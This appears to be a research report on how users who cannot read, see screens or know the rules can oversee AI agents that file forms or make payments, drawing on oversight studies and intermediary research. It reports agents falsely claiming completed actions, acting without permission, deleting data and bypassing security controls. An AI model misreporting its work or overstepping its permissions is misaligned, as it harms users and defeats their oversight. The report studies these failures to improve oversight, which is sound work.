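# Oversight of AI agents by users who cannot verify what the agent did

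## Who cannot check an agent's work, and what checking requires

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as making a payment or submitting a form. It can send in a pension application, for example, where a chatbot would only explain how to apply. Agents vary in autonomy, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measure in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* by how much an agent gets done between one point of human involvement and the next.

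Oversight means noticing that an agent is doing or has done something wrong, and being able to stop or correct it. With consumer agents, this mostly falls to whoever gave the instruction, and many users cannot do it. Some cannot read, or cannot read the language a form is written in. Some are blind and use agents designed for people who can watch a screen. Others have only a basic phone, or do not know which rules an office will apply to them.

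Verifying an agent's work means establishing what it did, and whether that was right, from evidence other than the agent's own word. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that the system that acted may also produce the explanation, the check and the statement of confidence. For example, when an agent tells a user that it has sent her application to the pension office, she has only its report until the office finds the application under a receipt number, which shows that it arrived.

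### Five things a user needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out four conditions under which a person supervising an AI system reduces risk. She needs causal power, which means she can take an action that makes a real difference (a stop button that doesn't work is not enough). She needs epistemic access, which means she knows enough about the situation to spot the risk and to know what would avert it. She also needs self-control, including the ability to keep paying attention, and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on this account. However, Sterz and her co-authors were considering high-risk systems with a designated supervisor, and they assume "certain basic knowledge", such as how to operate a computer at a consumer level, which the users discussed here may lack.

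Someone applying for her own pension has fitting intentions; nobody wants the form right more than she does. She is short of knowledge and power, and each of these bundles together abilities that can fail separately. Pulled apart, they give five things a user needs in order to oversee an agent:

1. to see what the agent did;
2. to understand it;
3. to know what would have been right;
4. to be able to stop the agent in time;
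5. to be able to get a mistake put right.

Stopping an action and repairing its effects can partly substitute for each other, since a payment does less harm if the bank can reverse it. But one kind of knowledge cannot make up for the lack of another. For example, a user who sees an entry and understands every word of it has no reason to object if they don't know the rule that applies to it.

Wang and colleagues' collection of 695 documented incidents includes cases of each failure. A user who asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop could not see which files it was removing until a folder with some 15 years of family photographs was gone. A coding agent in the Cursor editor deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to stop it. Google's Antigravity agent wiped a whole drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and recovery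 largely failed. Seeing the code is also little help to a user who does not know what it should do. An agent from Lovable, a company whose product writes apps on request, produced an access check that let in the people it should have blocked, and the check went out in more than 170 apps before anyone noticed.

Wang and colleagues conclude that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends on how a company deploys the agent as well as on the model. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it does not by itself give the user a way to see those that remain. Their collection of incidents comes from public repositories built largely on press reports, so it cannot show how common any failure is. It probably also misses users who cannot check an agent's work, because incidents are recorded only after somebody notices them.

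Developers have documented some of the five needs far better than others. Shi and DiFranzo searched 63 public papers, manuals and frameworks on agent systems for the controls around an agent's actions. They clearly identified monitoring traces (records of what the agent did) in 37 documents, but found the placement of checkpoints in only 6, a means of recovery in 2 and a way to contest the result in 1. The sample favoured technically detailed documents, and companies may have controls they do not publish. Even so, the best-documented safeguard is a written record, which is the least usable one for a person who cannot read.

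### Who lacks them

In 2024, 739 million adults and young people lacked basic literacy skills, two-thirds of them women, according to UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*. UNDP's *The words that change lives* (2026) still gives the same figure. The adult literacy rate was 88% in 2024, up from 86% in 2015. It was lower in Central and Southern Asia (77%) and sub-Saharan Africa (69%), according to a UNESCO fact sheet cited in Light of Truth's *International Literacy Day* (2025).

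These numbers understate the problem because the test behind them is so easy. UNESCO's rate counts people who can read and write a simple sentence about their daily life. It does not measure whether they can fill out a job application or follow health instructions (Our World in Data, 2026). Rich countries with near-universal literacy on this measure do much worse on a harder one. In the United States, 57 million adults, or 28%, are functionally illiterate, up from 18% just over a decade ago, according to *Adult Literacy Is Mysteriously Declining Across Many High-Income Countries* (Das, Dhuldhoya and Sager, 2026). Most of them can read something, but they struggle with forms, complicated scheduling messages and prescription directions, the kind of paperwork people would like to hand to an agent. People who need benefits are also often unable to read about them. More than half the women in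 India's poorest fifth of households cannot read at all, according to survey data in *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026).

People who read well in one language may still be unable to read a form in another. Adi Vaani, an Indian government platform, now translates text in nine tribal languages, and IANS's *AI-powered 'Adi Vaani' bridging digital divide for tribal communities* (2026) reports around 6,500 users a month. Translation lets people understand the form, but it matters who translates it. If the agent that filled in the form also translates it back, the same misreading of the user's answer can appear in both the form and the translation, which will then match.

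Blind users face an earlier difficulty, which is seeing what the agent did. Many agents that operate a computer expect the user to watch screenshots or changes in the interface, so Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, first had to build a version that works with a screen reader, the software that speaks the contents of a screen. Eight blind people used it for three weeks and gave it 1,258 commands in 12 desktop programs. The agent, which ran on GPT-5, completed 52.5% of them. Newer models may well do better, but how the agent failed is more instructive than how often. It only partly completed about a third of the commands. In one case it wrongly reported that Word had no option for custom margins. A sighted user could check this by glancing at the menu, but a blind user has to go through the menu with the screen reader, which is the work she wanted the agent to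 save her. Some participants kept banking and passwords away from the agent altogether, and one said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important."

A spoken or screen-readable log helps, but users have to learn how to use it. In *Morae* (2025), four totally or legally blind people tried an agent that listed its reasoning and steps in a numbered history, and the researchers wrote them a guide to reading it.

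Even users who can see and read well may have a device that makes checking an agent's work difficult. *Agentic Literacy Debt* (Nama, 2026) cites figures showing that 49% of rural residents in Asia and the Pacific use the internet, compared with 83% of urban residents. Many of those who don't will use an agent by phone call, if an agent reaches them at all. A call leaves no written record to review or show to a relative who can read. A follow-up text message would help, but on a shared phone it goes to whoever is holding the phone, who may be that relative or someone who should not know that money is coming.

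People in all of these groups may not know the rules, and neither do many fluent readers. A user may not know whether money from a son in the city counts as income, or whether a widow who owns a small plot belongs in the lower or higher category. She can hear every word on the form in her own language and still be unable to tell whether an entry is right. Better interfaces do not fix this, because the rules she needs to know are not on the screen.

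### Services that inform and services that act

Some of the services now reaching these people only give information. America.gov, a US government site that opened in September 2026 with Google as technology partner, draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility. It accepts spoken questions in English, Spanish and French. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the site can guide a person through an application but cannot file one. Forms, applications and renewals are to follow from 2027. Adi Vaani also only gives information. A wrong answer from such a service can waste someone's bus fare or make her miss a deadline, but a person still has to act on the answer before the official record changes, and a clerk at the counter may correct the mistake.

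Other services submit forms or make payments for the user. In India a customer can call a dedicated number, even from a phone without internet, and send money by speaking the recipient's number and the amount in Hindi, English or Telugu. As safeguards, the bank calls back to confirm and the customer keys in a PIN, according to ThePrint's *Mujhe EMI bharna hai*. In June 2026 the mobile operator Reliance Jio presented an agent that works within ordinary phone calls, needs no app and can book a cab or a restaurant table. Jio planned to offer it to more than 500 million users later in the year, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Reliance Jio Introduces Native AI Voice Agent To Phone Calls*. FormBharo, which Dalmia and her co-authors built, fills in a health programme's enrolment form over the phone and is in a pilot with low-income mothers in rural Maharashtra.

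Hello Ujjivan is the app of an Indian bank that lends mostly to groups of women. A customer says aloud that he wants to pay his loan instalment, and the voice bot opens the right page, where he takes over. ThePrint reports that customers who used to log in once in six months now do so once or twice a month. This is a gain for people whom text-based apps had shut out, many of whom would otherwise have to queue, go through a middleman or not apply at all. It should be weighed against the risks of agents.

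The line between informing and acting is also less clear than a product description suggests. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby. It bought a dozen for about $31 on his card, where he could see the charge.

### A pension application by phone

In a hypothetical case, a widow who cannot read calls a phone agent and asks it, in her own language, to apply for her pension. The form requires five entries, and the agent reads each one back to her before submitting the form.

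| Entry on the form | Can she check it by ear? | What she has to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Her name | The sound, yes; the spelling, no | Her own knowledge, but the office may match the spelling against her identity card |
| Her birth date | Yes, if she knows it | Her memory; her papers may carry a different date |
| Her husband's date of death | Yes | Her memory, and perhaps a certificate she cannot read |
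| Her bank account number | Only if she knows it by heart | A printed passbook |
| Her income category | No | Rules that nobody has explained to her |

She can say something useful about three entries but almost nothing about the other two, the account number and the income category. A wrong account number can send the money to a stranger, and a wrong income category can get the application rejected.

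Even the three better entries need care. When the agent repeats her birth date and she says yes, she has confirmed only what it heard. She has only the agent's own report of what it then typed into the form and whether it filed anything. In the study by Kodandaram and colleagues, an agent told to save a Word file as a PDF found the right menu and picked the right format, but never pressed the final Save button. An agent could likewise fill in every value on a pension application correctly and never submit it.

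She is no better able to intervene. She can hang up, but she does not know whether this cancels anything. If the agent makes a mistake, she may learn of it only months later, when her pension has not arrived, and she will not know whether the cause is a wrong account number, the wrong income category or a slow office.

### The user as the last safeguard

Much of the safety design of agents assumes that the user is the last safeguard and will catch whatever the developer's precautions miss. This widow's case casts doubt on that assumption. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users. Users read in guidelines and on-screen messages that they should review, audit and double-check, but the means of doing so are "virtually absent". America.gov carries the usual advice to double-check important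 information, which is reasonable for a literate visitor who can reach the official source in one click. Nama describes the user of an agent as someone with authority but no visibility, who typically grants access through a single "Allow" button. That essay has no data of its own and takes its evidence from neighbouring fields, so it is more a diagnosis than a finding.

People who can read also have trouble checking an agent's work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who could see and read an agent's trace missed small errors with large effects. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes programmers who remain responsible for code they may not understand well enough to evaluate.

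Still, the assumption has some basis. Nobody knows better than the widow when her husband died or what she asked for, so a design that left her out would lose the best evidence on those points. The mistake is to treat her as an equally good check on everything. If an agent asks her to confirm all five entries, she may well say yes to each, but two of those answers will be no evidence that the entries are correct.

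## What developers ask users to do, and how well skilled users do it

Developers designed the oversight features of today's agents for people who read a screen quickly and know software well, and researchers have mostly studied the same kind of people. These studies are a useful starting point for the case of the widow with her pension form, because if a software engineer misses an agent's mistake while looking straight at it, teaching the widow to read would not be enough to make her a good supervisor.

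### The controls a user gets

Magentic-UI, a research agent from Microsoft that works in a web browser, has most of the controls that commercial agents offer. In an example from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a user asks it to buy tickets to local museums. The agent shows a plan before it starts, and the user can edit the plan, for example to require that the agent use the museums' own websites. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can also present a plan and wait for approval.

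Developers also use confirmations, in which the agent pauses to ask the user to approve an action or a value. Magentic-UI asks before it makes a payment. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which describes the agent's risks and tests, OpenAI trained its ChatGPT agent to ask before it finalises anything that affects the world outside the chat, such as a purchase or an email.

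Users can watch the agent as it works. Magentic-UI shows the live browser beside a running description of each action. OpenAI sometimes requires users to watch. When the ChatGPT agent is in the user's email or bank account, a feature called Watch Mode pauses it if the user goes idle or leaves the conversation. Watch Mode can check that the user is present, but not that she understands what is on the screen.

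If the agent gets stuck, the user can take over the browser and do a step herself. OpenAI also uses takeover for sensitive information. Its first browser agent, Operator, asked users to type in passwords and card details themselves and took no screenshots while they did, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, from January 2025. This protects privacy, but it puts the user in control at a point where a mistake can be serious.

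Finally, the agent reports its answer and summarizes how it got there. It also shows the user a trace, which is a more detailed record of its steps, reasons and screenshots.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that software developers work with agents in much the same order: they set limits in advance, plan with the agent, monitor it as it runs and review its work afterwards. They also take shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

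Developers rely heavily on users to catch agents' mistakes. OpenAI's system card lists confirmations and Watch Mode as remedies for the risk that the agent makes a mistake or fails to ask for confirmation when it should. Both depend on the user noticing the problem, and confirmations do little when the agent fails to ask for them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed agent systems and found that 74% rely primarily on human evaluation and 68% run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. In an example from the same paper, people had to review 39% of one system's work and 30% of another's to reach the same reliability, although the two systems were almost equally accurate.

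In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) quote and dispute OpenAI's assurance to users of the ChatGPT agent that "you're always in control". Like Sterz and her co-authors, they argue that being able to intervene is of little use to a user who does not know the system or cannot see what it is doing. In the agents they observed, developers had put most of their effort into ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, and much less into helping users know the system and observe its work. They explain, plausibly, that adding a prompt is easier than designing a usable account of the agent's work.

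### How often agents ask, and how often users say yes

In OpenAI's tests, the ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, which the company considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test. Among critical actions, it asked 100% of the time before making payments or changing who can open a document, and 99.9% of the time before sending high-stakes messages. OpenAI also trained it to refuse some financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts. It refused these 89% of the time, and in the remaining cases a confirmation may be the only thing that stops a wrong transfer.

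These figures measure how reliably the agent asks, but not how well users answer. Anthropic has published more than anyone else on the quality of users' answers. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This rate does not by itself show carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them.

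The key measure is the detection rate, the chance that a checker objects to an item that is wrong. Anthropic measured it with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not its purpose. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester answered. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% of those shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

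There are reasons to discount this result a little. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, and people might look harder if their own files were at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the gap is very large, and it is consistent with how people behave on their own projects. About 62% of users have bypassed the requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests bypassed.

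In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls the problem "approval fatigue": people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, though, since the testers let through about five in six dangerous commands while still fresh. Haste probably plays a part. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) admitted to often approving with little thought when hurrying to finish work. Another thought that following an agent too closely defeats the purpose of having one. In the accompanying survey, 70.1% agreed that they pay more attention when the work is important or risky, which is sensible if they can tell which work is risky.

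A confirmation catches a mistake only if the agent asks and the user then objects, so the share of mistakes caught is the product of the two rates. If the agent asks 91% of the time and the user objects to 13.6% of the wrong items, confirmations stop about 12% of mistakes. If the agent always asked, they would stop 13.6%. The figures come from different products and the calculation is only an illustration, but nearly all the possible improvement would come from users objecting to more of the wrong items.

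Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some of this difference must be because plans need changing more often than commands do. But users also know what they want done, so they can judge a plan more easily than the line of code in a permission request.

Anthropic has concluded that users mostly shouldn't be the ones approving each action. In August 2026 it made the automated check the default in Claude Code on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most Claude apps. The check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It would probably not catch the error in the widow's income category, because she asked for the form to be sent and the mistake is one value inside it.

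People who stop approving an agent's every step may still supervise it. Experienced users of Claude Code let it run for longer but interrupt more often when something seems unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. This is probably a better habit than clicking through a hundred requests, but it only works for users who can tell when something is unusual.

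### What people miss when checking is the whole job

A programmer who approves a command in the middle of a project is also thinking about other things. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested people whose only task was to check an agent's work. They ran three studies with Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Eight people took part in two of the studies, so there were 28 participants in all.

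They began by watching people use the agent for three tasks at once. One task was to put a pizza in an online cart, and one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant believed the log, which listed three items in the cart, but the cart in the browser held two. This was the only failure in nine completed attempts, and it happened on the easiest task.

The hardest task was working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants working with the agent got it wrong in ten of twelve attempts. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the user lived outside Washington State, and residency affects the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to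 be watching at the right moment.

Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter ways of presenting a finished task: a flowchart of the steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the answer's requirements, shown with the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist, but the ranking is rough because the tasks differed between designs. Participants often said they accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

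In the final study, the researchers built the checklist into the full trace, with highlights and links from each requirement to its evidence, and compared this version with the ordinary display. Participants knew their only job was to decide whether each answer was right. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
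| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new display, but they did not catch more of them. Based on the published averages, participants accepted the wrong answer in 11 of 24 cases with each display. Accuracy rose slightly only because they doubted fewer right answers, and the difference is too small to mean anything with 12 participants. The new display also made people more confident when they were wrong.

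The researchers suspect the green tick marks on the checklist. They had prepared these by hand from the agent's own account, which presented the agent's claims more clearly but did not verify them. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the user saw a tick.

Catching 13 of 24 errors (54%) is much better than 13.6%. The two studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but it makes sense that people do better when they know they are looking for errors and have minutes to spend on each one. Few users will spend minutes looking for errors every time an agent asks for confirmation.

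The kind of error also matters. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes delivered correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily caught the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, typically after running a generic check that could not have exposed the problem. In earlier interviews for the same paper, one person recalled accepting AI output without much thought until it cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it". A pension form with the wrong income category gives the user no such warning, because the office's website accepts it like any other form.

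An answer can even be right while the work behind it is wrong. Passi and Singh spent time in a computational biology laboratory whose scientists were testing agents on routine analyses. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies walk with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly was close to the average, so the result fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the error only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

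Reviewing an agent's work takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a team of five agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words.

### When the agent's report is false

The cart with two items is one example of a wider class of failure in which the agent reports doing something it did not do. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for complaints about agents. They were studying how agents carry out delegated work, so they excluded complaints that an agent wasn't capable enough. They found 4,367 posts that described at least one failure, and sorted the 6,623 failures in those posts into 23 kinds.

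False reports of the agent's own actions made up 10.3% of the instances. One user had an agent update 15 files and later discovered that it had not actually updated one of them, although it had reported otherwise. Another 4.2% were cases in which the agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. Complaints that an agent asked too much were rarer, at 1.2%. (These are shares of complaints. They do not show how often agents do any of this.)

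The researchers then asked 73 experienced users to read short scenarios based on real posts and rate how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 kinds of failure, those rated more serious also tended to be rated harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Bypassing a security control, acting without permission and falsely reporting actions were among the kinds rated both serious and hard to notice.

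The participants gave opinions and did not have to catch any failures, and some may have rated a failure as serious because it sounded hard to notice. Each person rated only five kinds of failure, so each kind has between 14 and 17 ratings. The sample is also very different from the users this report is about, since nearly all of the 73 participants had a university degree and 45% worked in software engineering. The posts were in English, most of the communities were about coding or building with AI, and people are more likely to post about a failure that is unusual or annoying. Failures that users never discover cannot appear in the posts. Mittal and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and use the posts only to identify kinds of failure.

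Their participants also said that after a false report from the agent, they tend to check its output by hand. One now makes a habit of comparing the files before and after, "rather than trusting the agent's summary of what it changed". This properly verifies the work because the comparison does not come from the agent. A caller with a basic phone has no equivalent of the tool programmers use to make this comparison.

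### A study in which supervision helped

The best evidence on the other side comes from research on manipulative web design, such as pre-ticked boxes, confusingly worded questions and important details hidden in fine print. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one manipulation. Their 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator doing the other eight. They could let a recording run, which counted as approval, or skip it, which counted as disagreement.

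The paper reports that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent, but its own table shows this in only ten. In four of the 14, everybody avoided the manipulation either way, and in the remaining two tasks people did worse when supervising. Some of the ten gains are large. With boxes ticked in advance, 33% of people avoided the manipulation when working alone and 80% when supervising. With trick questions, the figures were 45% and 82%.

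It is less clear how much of this was due to the people and how much to Operator, because the comparison is with people working alone, not with Operator working alone. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator on its own avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. People who supervised it avoided the manipulation at least 91% of the time in each of those 11 tasks, but that may be as much the agent's doing as theirs. The five tasks in which it stopped to ask are a better test of what the people contributed. Their success rate in those tasks ranged from 82% for the trick question to 25% for a needless demand to register an account. In four of the five, they still did better than people working alone, although each group had only 10 to 12 people, so a difference of ten percentage points is about one person. A question at the right moment seemed to help,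 but many people approved what they should have refused.

Participants escaped manipulations mostly by being cautious. They often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, even though they had never identified the manipulation.

Supervision also caused problems. People looked where the agent looked and missed the rest of the page. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Asked whether anything was manipulative, participants answered "no" 66% of the time when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone. The split screen was tiring because the agent's text and the live page both kept changing. Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent had made its choices, which took effort away from examining the website. Participants also felt less in control, especially when the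 agent picked one of several reasonable products without consulting them. Tang and colleagues conclude that supervision moves some of the risk elsewhere, which seems fair. The study used 2025 agents, and newer ones may resist these tricks better, but the problems with supervision come from watching and would remain with a better model.

### From skilled users to people who cannot read

None of these studies included people who cannot read, so anything they imply about such users is an inference. For reviewing a trace, the inference is fairly strong. A technology worker can use a trace in every way that a person who cannot read can, and the workers relied mainly on reading. Having the trace read aloud would be of limited help. At an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute, the agents' exchange about presidents' birthplaces would last 48 minutes, and a listener can't skim it or glance from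 the log to the cart. She also can't redo the task herself on the web, as many participants did in the last of Grunde-McLaughlin's studies. Thirteen errors caught out of 24 is therefore probably a generous upper limit for users who cannot read.

Some things count in her favour. Programmers answer dozens or hundreds of requests a day, while she may deal with an agent a few times a year, so she would have no approval fatigue. She may also care a great deal about the result. But Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands before they could have been tired, and caring about the result would not help her read a log. She might also be more suspicious than an engineer and stop the agent whenever anything seemed odd, which is how Tang's participants protected themselves. However, she would lose her pension application by stopping, whereas they were only abandoning a pretend purchase.

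The inference doesn't hold when the agent asks her, out loud, about her own life. Reviewing a trace takes reading, technical knowledge and patience, but she needs none of these to say when her husband died, and a software engineer has no advantage over her. The skilled users' scores don't show how well she would do, because the studies measured a different ability.

There are some hints that a user who cannot verify an agent's work could still oversee it well. Ten of the 12 people in the aquarium task failed to notice that the agent had put them down as living outside Washington State. Presumably they all knew where they lived, but they missed the error because it was buried in a trace. One short question would have brought it out. Claude Code's users approve almost every command but send back 39% of its plans. In Tang's study, 70% of people working alone noticed when a website slipped an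 extra item into their cart, because they knew they had wanted only one. The biologists whom Passi and Singh observed could check an analysis without reading a log. A walking fly moves its left and right legs in turn, so the two lines on a plot of leg positions should rise and fall alternately. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This check takes a glance, and it works because the scientist knows how flies walk.

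The widow knows her own household, so she can answer "Does your son send you money, and how much?" better than anyone. She has no such advantage with "You are in the lower income category, is that right?", even though both questions concern the same money and she could hear both over the same phone. Her answer to the first question gives the agent a fact it can use, but the agent still has to turn that fact into a category, and she is no better able to check that step than before.

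## How people already rely on human intermediaries, and why they trust them

Before AI agents existed, a widow who could not read her pension form would probably have asked her son, a neighbour who went to school or a man with a computer near the pension office to fill it in. Researchers in ICT4D, the study of digital technology in low-income settings, call such a helper an intermediary, meaning a person who operates a digital service for someone who cannot use it alone. People who depend on intermediaries already have to oversee work they cannot inspect, and some of the ways they cope with this would carry over to an AI agent.

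### Using a technology through someone else

Parikh and Ghosh (2006), in *Understanding and designing for intermediated information tasks in India*, distinguished primary users, who have the access and skills to operate a device, from secondary users, who rely on primary users to operate it for them. A typical primary user is the operator of a village internet kiosk who looks up and prints information for customers. Parikh and Ghosh worried about the power this gives the operator, who decides what to search for and what to pass on. A customer who asks for one benefit form and gets it, for example, may never learn that the same website listed a more generous scheme.

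*Intermediated technology use in developing communities* (Sambasivan, Cutrell and colleagues, 2010) describes three types of intermediation among family and neighbours in two Bangalore slums. The types differ in how much the helper does. *Production of Use* (Sambasivan, 2012) gives a fuller account of the fieldwork, based on 110 hours with 22 domestic workers. Eight of the 22 women owned a phone, compared with 18 of their husbands.

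In *proximate enabling*, the helper works the controls and the user gets the result directly. For example, Sushila, who never went to school, wanted to phone her daughter. Her employer found the number in the phone's contacts, dialled it and ended the call when Sushila had finished talking.

In *proximate translation*, the user can work the device but cannot understand what it shows. Mythili, for example, managed to open a text message and then shouted for her 12-year-old daughter, who was learning English at school, to read it out. It was a notice from the phone company that she had five rupees of credit left.

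In *surrogate usage*, the helper does everything and the user may never go near the device. For example, when women asked Sharanya, who worked for a local charity, about reproductive problems she could not advise on, she looked up medical websites and read the printouts to them.

These arrangements leave the user with very different chances of noticing a mistake. Sushila could tell at once whether her daughter had answered, even though she did not know which buttons her employer pressed. The women listening to Sharanya had to rely entirely on her account of what was on the website. An AI agent that files a pension application is also a surrogate, and the user may not see the result for months.

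### Who people ask

Chile is a good place to see whether people still need helpers once a government has put nearly everything online. According to official figures, 89% of government procedures were digital in 2023, and 94% of households had internet access. *The Missing Link* (Toro-Maureira, Olivares and colleagues, 2024) analysed face-to-face interviews with 1,200 people from 2023. About 46% had never used ClaveÚnica, the national digital identity, for a government procedure, although nearly everyone has one. The interviewers also asked whom people had turned to for help with digital procedures, and respondents could name several.

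| Person asked for help | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Son or daughter | 42% |
| Another relative | 25% |
| Friend | 23% |
| Neighbour | 20% |
| Spouse or partner | 20% |
| Work colleague | 13% |
| Civil servant | 7% |
| Neighbourhood leader | 4% |
| Municipal councillor | 2% |

Toro-Maureira and colleagues call family members and peers "close" intermediaries. They call civil servants, community leaders and politicians "hierarchical" intermediaries, because they have some formal or symbolic authority over the person they help. Children didn't fit neatly into either group in the statistical analysis, probably because people ask them for help as much because they are young as because they are family.

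For oversight, the main difference between these helpers is what they want. A son wants his mother to get her pension. A civil servant may also want to improve the office's coverage figures, and a councillor may want her vote. An AI agent has no such wishes, but the organisation that runs it has its own interests. A ministry might want fewer people at its counters, and a company might want her to keep using its app. She can usually guess what her councillor wants, but that is harder with a company she has never heard of.

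The table probably understates the role of paid helpers, because the list of answers didn't include internet cafés or form-fillers. Anyone who paid a stranger had to answer "other", which 2% of respondents did. About 15% said they knew nobody who could help them with technology.

### Why people trust a helper

Chandrika, one of the women in Bangalore, bought a stereo and could not work it. Her sister said the grocer's son usually helped her own family with electronics, so Chandrika asked him, and her family has gone to him ever since. Trust in these neighbourhoods typically began with a recommendation from someone close and grew through repeated dealings. People also chose different helpers for different jobs. Gauri asked her eight-year-old grandson about her phone and an educated neighbour about her video player.

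People who received help returned the favours, though not always to the same person or on fixed terms. Janaki looked after her neighbours' children when the parents were late home from work, and sometimes shared food with them. Because the helper also needs her, the person being helped has some standing and a little power. If the grocer's son is careless with a customer's stereo, his father will hear about it in the shop.

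People may keep using a middleman even when they could do without one. Oreglia and Srinivasan (2019), in *Human and non-human intermediation in rural agricultural markets*, studied farmers in Myanmar and fishing communities in Kerala and found that brokers stayed, although many people had expected mobile phones to push them out. One small tea trader in Myanmar could get a slightly better price in a nearby town but would have to wait two or three months for the money, while local buyers paid sooner. Tea growers who had once ridden into town to sell went back to using their village shopkeeper, because the higher price did not cover the petrol and a lost day in the fields.

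Oreglia and Srinivasan also point out that a single sale is usually part of a longer relationship, and that in Myanmar shared ethnicity was one basis for trust. A broker can adapt when the market or the politics change, but the expertise built into a phone service tends to be fixed. That contrast is weaker now, because an AI agent can deal with situations its developers did not foresee. But it cannot advance a farmer its own money or vouch for her to a wholesaler who has known it for years. An agent that does only the paperwork therefore replaces just one of several things a good middleman does.

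People also want to know who is behind a service. For *eKichabi v2*, Raghunath, Metzger and colleagues (2024) built a phone directory of 9,833 farm-related businesses in the Kagera region of Tanzania. In tests with villagers, adding the owners' names greatly increased trust in the listings, probably because a villager can ask around about a named person. In a small pilot, the researchers then trained *wakalas*, the local people who handle cash for mobile money services, to help customers use the directory on basic phones. People trusted and used the directory more when a wakala helped them.

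All this gives a human helper reasons to be careful that an AI agent does not have. The agent has no family in the village and feels no shame. The company behind it can lose customers and might worry about a press scandal, but it will not notice when one widow stops calling. She can go to the grocer's house to complain, but with a phone agent she may have only the number she called, where the same agent answers.

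An AI agent can gain some trust from an institution or person its users already know. When a bank offers an agent to its own customers, they can at least go to a branch if something goes wrong. Sambasivan built a system that phoned sex workers in Bangalore with recorded reminders about loan payments and medical tests. She argues that the voice of a familiar leader or peer lets such a system draw on existing trust. A real person had recorded those reminders. If a company gave an AI agent a friendly local voice, people might trust it for the same reason, even though nobody they knew had agreed to what it said.

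However, a helper's reputation is reliable only if people can notice the helper's mistakes. Chandrika's sister could tell whether the stereo played, so she had sound evidence for her recommendation. If the grocer's son put the widow in the wrong income category, she might blame the office when her pension didn't arrive, and go on recommending him because he was kind and did not charge. Local ties protect people well against theft and rudeness, which they recognise, but much less against an honest error on a form. For such errors, a human helper has less of an advantage over an AI agent than the villagers' trust suggests.

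### What the user gives up

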